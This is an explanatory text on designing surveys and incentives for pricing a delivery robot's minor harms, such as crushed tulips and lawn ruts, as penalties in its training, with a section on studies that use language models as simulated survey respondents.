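A designer could instead ask labellers to predict how residents would vote, and pay them according to how closely their predictions match a sample of real votes. That would replace a question about the labeller's own values, which nobody can check, with a factual one. The penalty's accuracy would then depend on the residents' votes.

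The designs have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Design | Where researchers tested or used it | Use in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Stated amounts with no real payment | Surveys and chat replies | Tested for chat replies |
| Bonuses for agreeing with other labellers | Chat replies | Used for chat replies, with no reported test of their effect |
| Votes that may count | Surveys and the ticket experiment | Proposal |
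| Cheap talk and the truth serum | Questions about donations and apps | Proposal |
| A fixed budget of votes | Opinion surveys | Proposal |
| Pay for predicting residents' votes | No test in the studies described here | Proposal |
| A chance that one answer governs a real agent | No direct test, though the ticket experiment is similar | Proposal |

A fixed budget forces people to choose between harms. In *quadratic voting*, each person receives a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on an item uses n² credits. Someone with 125 credits who minds a crushed flower bed twice as much as a rutted lawn does best to cast 10 votes on the first and 5 on the second, using 100 and 25 credits. If each vote used one credit, she would do best to cast all 125 votes on the flower bed. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Understanding Survey Response* reports that 65 per cent of people completed a survey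 in this format, compared with 68 per cent for ordinary rating scales, so the extra effort put off few people.

The votes show the ratios between harms but not the overall scale of the penalty, because a labeller who minds every harm twice as much as another still has the same 125 credits. The designer can set the scale by including an item such as "the customer pays $1 more". The results will still depend on what else is on the list, and a labeller loses nothing by allocating her credits carelessly.

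Labellers would have more reason to answer truthfully if their answers affected them. The company could pick one of a labeller's answers at random and have a robot in her home act on it. If she gives 200 answers and acting on a false one would cost her $5, the expected cost of each false answer is 2.5 cents, or about six seconds' pay at $15 an hour. If she gives only ten answers, the expected cost is 50 cents, or two minutes' pay. A designer has to choose between many answers with weak incentives and a few with strong ones. The approach is also limited to mild harms, since no company should let a robot injure someone to check an answer.

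The people affected already have a stake, but they also need a reason not to exaggerate. If residents set the penalty and the customer bears the whole burden of the detour, any resident who dislikes the robot can ask for an enormous penalty without losing anything.

The company could instead offer to share the $5 saving, paying each of the forty households 12.5 cents per crossing if a majority agrees to allow the shortcut. Johnston and colleagues consider willingness-to-accept questions practical where an agency can offer people lower charges, and this question is consistent with the residents' right to the flowers. If the result is binding and residents don't expect a better offer later, each resident's best choice is to vote honestly.

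Even when residents vote honestly, the result can lead to the wrong penalty. Suppose thirty households lose 5 cents from each crossing and ten lose $1. The proposal passes by thirty votes to ten, although the residents lose $11.50 in total and receive only $5. To learn the total loss, the company would have to offer different payments on many similar estates and see how support changed.

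## Describing and comparing harms

The price a resident puts on crushed tulips depends partly on how a survey presents the damage. The survey can show her one amount of damage or several, describe the damage in a sentence or show it on film, and start with a single plant or the whole garden.

### Several sizes side by side

In *separate evaluation* people judge one option alone, and in *joint evaluation* they see two or more together. Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 for the smaller and $20 for the larger. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger.

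Hsee explains such reversals with the *evaluability hypothesis*. People who judge something alone often rely on the features that are easy to evaluate, even if other features matter more. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

Hsee (1998) found that when people each saw only one dinnerware set, they judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Labellers who each see one photograph of a robot's damage could make a similar mistake and rate ten crushed tulips in an otherwise perfect bed as worse than thirty in a scruffy one. The mistake is easier to notice when the photographs are side by side.

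Joint evaluation has its own bias, because it draws attention to whatever is easy to compare. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) gives an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which one CD changer holds 5 discs with 0.003 per cent distortion and another holds 20 discs with 0.01 per cent. People would pay more for the 20-disc changer when evaluating each separately, but more for the one with less distortion when evaluating them together. Most listeners probably couldn't hear the difference in distortion. Marginal Revolution's post of the same title (2018) similarly objects that a dictionary with twice the entries may be worse, since it is heavier and slower to search. Residents who compare ten crushed tulips with twelve might likewise put a price on a difference they wouldn't notice in the garden.

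### Consistency on demand

The NOAA panel feared that people asked about several sizes of harm would only make their answers consistent with each other. On this view, a resident would say $4 for whichever picture she saw first, then adjust the figure when the next picture showed more or fewer flowers.

Randomising the order can test this. If people only adjust a standard opening answer, those who see the small harm first will adjust upwards and those who see the large harm first will adjust downwards, so the first group will name higher amounts overall. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, asked people what they would pay to protect 20 per cent and 50 per cent of the Amazon rainforest, in random order. The order had no significant effect (p = 0.48). This is some evidence against pure adjustment, although the 246 participants were too few to rule out a moderate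 effect.

Passing this test wouldn't show that the overall level of the prices is right, because people can adjust sensibly from an arbitrary starting point, as they did in the noise experiments.

The panel's objection also assumes that a separate answer is closer to a value the person already had. If residents make up a price on the spot in both formats, neither answer reflects a prior value, and the joint answer at least uses more information. A resident who sees that she has priced one tulip and a hundred almost equally can decide whether she means it. Separate groups are still needed to test whether size affects people who see no comparison. A designer can get both kinds of answer by asking each person about one size first and then showing the others.

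### Pictures, film and reminders

People may also ignore the size of a harm because they can't picture it. Chung gave participants a nine-minute tour of the Amazon, either in a virtual-reality headset or as a film on an iPad. For the headset version, the room was heated to 32°C and smelled of rain on soil. Both versions ended with a satellite view that zoomed out to show how much forest each programme would protect.

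With the headset, average willingness to pay rose from £7.20 for 20 per cent of the forest to £12.76 for 50 per cent. With the film, it rose from £6.27 to £10.49. The scope elasticities were 0.588 and 0.576, so the headset, heat and smell had no detectable effect on elasticity. Both are higher than the elasticities calculated earlier for birds and wilderness areas.

Chung concludes that such displays can overcome scope insensitivity, but the study had no group that read only text. Every participant also priced both areas, so comparing them side by side could have produced the whole effect. Chung describes a more direct test by Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh (2017), who compared computer-generated film with text and still images in a New Zealand survey about coastal erosion. The film made people slightly more sensitive to the amount of dune restoration but not to the length of a seawall, perhaps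 because a longer seawall looks much the same.

Among headset users, people who found the experience more realistic responded more to the size of the protected area, and people who felt ill responded less. These are correlations, since Chung did not randomly vary realism or discomfort. For the flower bed, a few photographs of the bed with each amount of damage would probably work as well as a headset. The designer should keep the angle and lighting the same, so that only the damage changes.

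Even with better pictures, people overstated how much they would donate. Half the participants could make real donations and the other half answered hypothetically. The hypothetical amounts were 4.6 to 5.3 times the real ones, even though Chung reminded people of their budgets and warned them about overstatement. Everyone received the reminder, so we can't tell from this study whether it helped.

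Reminding residents of substitutes, such as a second flower bed nearby, addresses a different error. The reminder should lower the prices named by residents who had forgotten the other bed and leave other residents' prices unchanged. But it is misleading if the robot also puts the second bed at risk.

### Starting from the whole

In top-down questioning, people value a whole category of harm first and then divide that amount among its parts. A resident might say what she would pay to prevent all the robot's damage in a year, then split that amount among the flowers, the lawn and the noise. This keeps the values of the individual harms from adding up to more than she would pay in total, which can happen when each is priced separately.

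Because the question requires the parts to add up to the whole, the designer can't test whether people's values would add up without that requirement. The choice of whole also affects the amount given to every part. In the Vancouver survey, the amount for rescue equipment was more than five times as high when the questions started from disaster preparedness instead of all environmental services.

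A robot's designer can start with a less arbitrary set of harms, those the robot can cause on its likely routes. Some residents should still price the important packages of harms directly, because a resident who divides $20 among ten harms may assign $2 to each without thinking about any of them.

### Choices between packages

A *discrete choice experiment* infers prices from people's choices between packages that differ in several features, including cost. A resident might choose between crushed flowers with cheap parcels and a rutted lawn with dearer ones. Researchers then fit a formula to many such choices. For two harms it might be

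loss = a·F + b·R + k·F·R + c·cost

where F is 1 if the robot crushes flowers and 0 if it doesn't, and R does the same for ruts. The price of crushed flowers alone is a/c, and the price of ruts alone is b/c. The term with *k* lets the two harms together be worth more or less than their sum.

Leaving out *k* can change the robot's route. Suppose, as before, that residents price crushed flowers at $4, ruts at $4, and both together at $4.50. A formula without *k*, fitted to the three prices by least squares, gives $2.83 for each harm and $5.67 for the pair. The robot then gives up a $5 saving to avoid damage that residents priced at $4.50. With *k* included, the formula matches all three prices. Johnston and colleagues recommend designs that allow for such interactions, but note that basic analyses typically assume the values add up.

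Some economists presented these experiments as a way to avoid the criticisms of contingent valuation. Carson and Czajkowski reject that claim in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*. They argue that single yes-or-no questions, with enough separate samples, can estimate anything a more complex experiment can, without order effects. The experiment's real advantage is that it gets much more information from each person. An influential 1994 study asked each person to make 16 choices among three options, an amount of data that economists had thought impossible to collect.

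Asking more questions does not always produce better answers. Johnston and colleagues cite two studies in which choices became less consistent as designs became more complex and statistically efficient. People cope by ignoring some features or using rules of thumb. Studies comparing the two formats have found mixed results on whether they produce similar prices.

Johnston and colleagues suggest choosing the question format based on how people think about the harm. Describing a flower bed by its separate features makes sense if residents see it as a collection of plants. But if they care about how the whole bed looks, a table of plant counts may leave out what they value, and a single question about the whole bed is better.

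### Choosing where to live

In *An Iterative Choice Approach to Valuing Clean Lakes, Rivers, and Streams*, Magat, Huber and Viscusi (2000) asked people to imagine moving to one of two regions that differed only in the cost of living and the share of lakes and rivers with good water. In the first choice, one region cost $100 a year more than home and had good water in 50 per cent of its lakes and rivers. The other cost $250 more and had good water in 65 per cent.

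The cleaner region cost $150 more and had 15 percentage points more good water, so anyone indifferent between the two regions valued each point at $10. If someone chose the cheaper region, the computer raised its cost to $150, which made the cleaner region only $100 more expensive, or $6.67 a point. The questions continued until the person was indifferent or the computer had narrowed the value to a range.

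Before these choices, people practised on questions where one region was better in every respect. If they chose the worse one, the computer explained the error and asked again. 62 of about 410 people still failed at least one consistency check. Magat and colleagues left them out of the main results, though including them made fairly little difference. The excluded people were more often retired, students or non-white, so a designer who excludes similar respondents also changes whose views set the penalty.

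The remaining 348 people valued a percentage point of good water at $22.40 on average. Later in the interview they voted on a policy that would clean up the water in return for a higher tax, and their votes implied a value of $18.60. The quarter of people who gave the lowest values in the first exercise averaged $12.89 in the vote, and the quarter who gave the highest averaged $26.73. People with higher values in one format therefore tended to have higher values in the other, although the overall levels differed by about a fifth.

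The agreement is less impressive because both exercises opened with the same price of $10 a point, which could have pulled the two sets of answers towards each other. A designer who copies the method should randomize the opening price.

Imagining a move also keeps people from treating their present situation as the baseline. A resident could choose between an estate where robots cross the flower beds and a more expensive one where they don't, without giving up anything she already has or paying to keep it. This may reduce the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, but it doesn't determine who has the right to the flower bed on the estate where she actually lives.

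### Discussion and pretesting

Residents could also discuss the damage before they value it, which may correct mistakes that photographs wouldn't reveal. For example, a gardener can explain which plants will grow back, and a wheelchair user can explain why the robot shouldn't block the pavement.

Discussion can also spread an arbitrary number through a group. The bidding in the noise experiments showed that agreement within one group is weak evidence that a price is well-founded. Johnston and colleagues report similar criticism of focus groups, whose members do not answer independently, and mention a compromise in which people complete the questionnaire alone before discussing it. A designer could collect a second private answer after the discussion and compare several groups that never met. If the groups move towards different prices, discussion has produced agreement within each group without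 finding a value common to all of them.

Discussion is more clearly useful for developing the questionnaire. For most surveys, Johnston and colleagues recommend at least four to six focus groups, and more when the subject is unfamiliar. One-to-one interviews can then show how individuals understand each question, and a pilot survey can test the range of prices. Participants should come from the population that will answer the final survey. Four groups of ten would use up all forty households on the estate, so a designer would need to recruit from similar estates.

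Johnston and colleagues also advise that the questionnaire should state what will happen without the policy, what the policy would change and how, and who would pay, how often and for how long. If the damage is uncertain, the questionnaire should give the chance of it, perhaps as a grid with some squares coloured in. Follow-up questions should check whether people understood and believed the description. Johnston and colleagues warn against undefined words such as "high" and "low", and the same advice applies to "mild" and "severe" in robot training.

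### Language models as respondents

Surveys of this kind are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried asking language models instead. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a published survey about water quality in American rivers. They asked each model to advise a household how to vote on a cleaner-water policy, varying the tax from $20 to $3,000 a year.

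Two older, smaller models mostly voted yes regardless of the tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years and the household earned $75,000. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 per cent of the time at that tax. Two other models valued a large region less than a single watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons.

The newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of response to price, size and income that Alexander and Kling could score. But their valuations averaged about four and six times the human ones, respectively. People valued one improvement to local water at an average of $316 a year, compared with $1,155 for Sonnet 5 and $1,623 for Terra. The gap shows that a set of valuations can pass these coherence tests and still be several times higher than people's. It doesn't prove the models wrong, because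 an adviser need not copy what people would say.

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, report better results for personal choices. They asked GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. The model's choices had a correlation of 0.33 with a person's choices, compared with 0.22 between two people. When the model answered without reasoning first, its trade-offs between income and a longer life or an easier job were within 50 per cent of the human figures. Reasoning improved its predictions of people's choices but made these trade-offs less accurate.

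An error of 50 per cent could change what the delivery robot does. If the true penalty is $6, the model's answer could be anywhere from $3 to $9, and a penalty below $5 would not outweigh the saving of $5. The model's training data may also contain far more about careers and long lives than about what a particular flower bed means to the people who live near it.

Models are better at describing groups than individuals. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), two models' answers followed the average pattern among similar people but correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the particular people they were imitating. Simulated residents may therefore miss a keen gardener whose loss outweighs everyone else's convenience. More background may help in some cases. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) found that information beyond demographics made models better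 at predicting what people would accept in return for giving up various goods. But in the life-story study, adding each person's demographics and attitudes made little difference.

Using models to choose between questionnaires is also risky, because a model can reproduce average answers without reproducing how people react to a change. The title of *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026), a paper on simulated climate surveys, describes this problem. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated published choice experiments with simulated respondents. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, they argue that agreement on whether a feature makes an option better or worse isn't enough to justify replacing people with models. Models can still find ambiguous wording before a pilot, even if the prices they give are wrong.

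### A protocol for the flower bed

A designer could combine these methods in seven steps. Each step needs a stopping rule that the designer writes down before seeing the answers.

| Step | What it checks | Result that should stop use of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the damage with counts and photographs, and pretest the description | Whether residents price the harm the robot would cause | Many residents describe some other harm when interviewers ask what they priced |
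| 2. Ask separate groups about 1, 10 and 100 tulips | Response to size | The price falls as the damage grows, or any rise is too small to distinguish from chance |
| 3. Price a package of tulips and ruts, then its parts in sequence | Adding up | The package price and the sum of the parts lead to different routes |
| 4. Ask for both willingness to pay and willingness to accept | Dependence on who has the right to the bed | The two answers lead to different routes and nobody has decided who has the right |
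| 5. Record reasons for refusals, zeros and extreme answers | Protests | Another reasonable way of coding them changes the route |
| 6. Fit the penalty and compare it with the raw answers | Distortion from the formula | The formula and a directly priced package lead to different routes |
| 7. Report a range | Precision | The robot's saving lies inside the range |

Suppose the delivery company serves many similar estates, each with forty households. It decides in advance that residents have the right to their flower beds, so it mainly asks what they would accept. It surveys six groups of 250 households, and each household votes once on a stated amount. A few cents per crossing would seem trivial, so the questionnaire describes fifty crossings a year, with the bed recovering in between, and offers a yearly discount on the estate's service charge. The company converts the answers into an average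 total for an estate per crossing:

| What residents price | Question | Total per crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 crushed tulip | Accept | $4.00 |
| 10 crushed tulips | Accept | $7.00 |
| 100 crushed tulips | Accept | $13.00 |
| Ruts, after the robot has crushed 10 tulips and paid for them | Accept | $1.50 |
| 10 crushed tulips and ruts | Accept | $8.00 |
| 10 crushed tulips and ruts | Pay to prevent | $4.40 |

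The price residents name rises with the damage, with an elasticity of about 0.26. Their prices for the parts of the package add up to $8.50, close to the $8 they named for the whole, and a penalty at either figure would keep the robot from taking the shortcut, which is worth $5. Residents would pay only $4.40 to prevent the damage, and a penalty that low would send the robot across the bed. This conflict between the figures would stop the process if the company hadn't already decided who has the right.

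The company then fits a penalty for crushing *n* tulips:

penalty = $4 × n^0.25 + $1.20 if the robot leaves ruts

For ten tulips and ruts, the formula gives $8.31, which is between the package price and the sum of the separate prices. It should apply only up to 100 tulips, the largest harm anyone priced, and only while the bed recovers between crossings.

These figures exclude residents who refused to answer and gave a reason. Counting those who wouldn't take the company's money as zero lowers the price of the package to $7.40. Assigning the highest payment in the survey to those who said no sum was enough raises it to $10. Sampling error widens the range to $6–$12. The whole range is above the $5 saving, so the robot stays on the pavement.

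After voting, each resident also sees the three sizes side by side and says how much worse the largest is than the middle one. If the typical answer is four times, and the middle size is priced at $7, then the price of 100 tulips is $28, compared with $13 from the separate groups. The company should report both figures. A route through the middle of the bed that saves $10 fails at either price, but one that saves $20 passes at $13 and fails at $28. The robot should stay off the second route until the company has asked residents which comparison they endorse.
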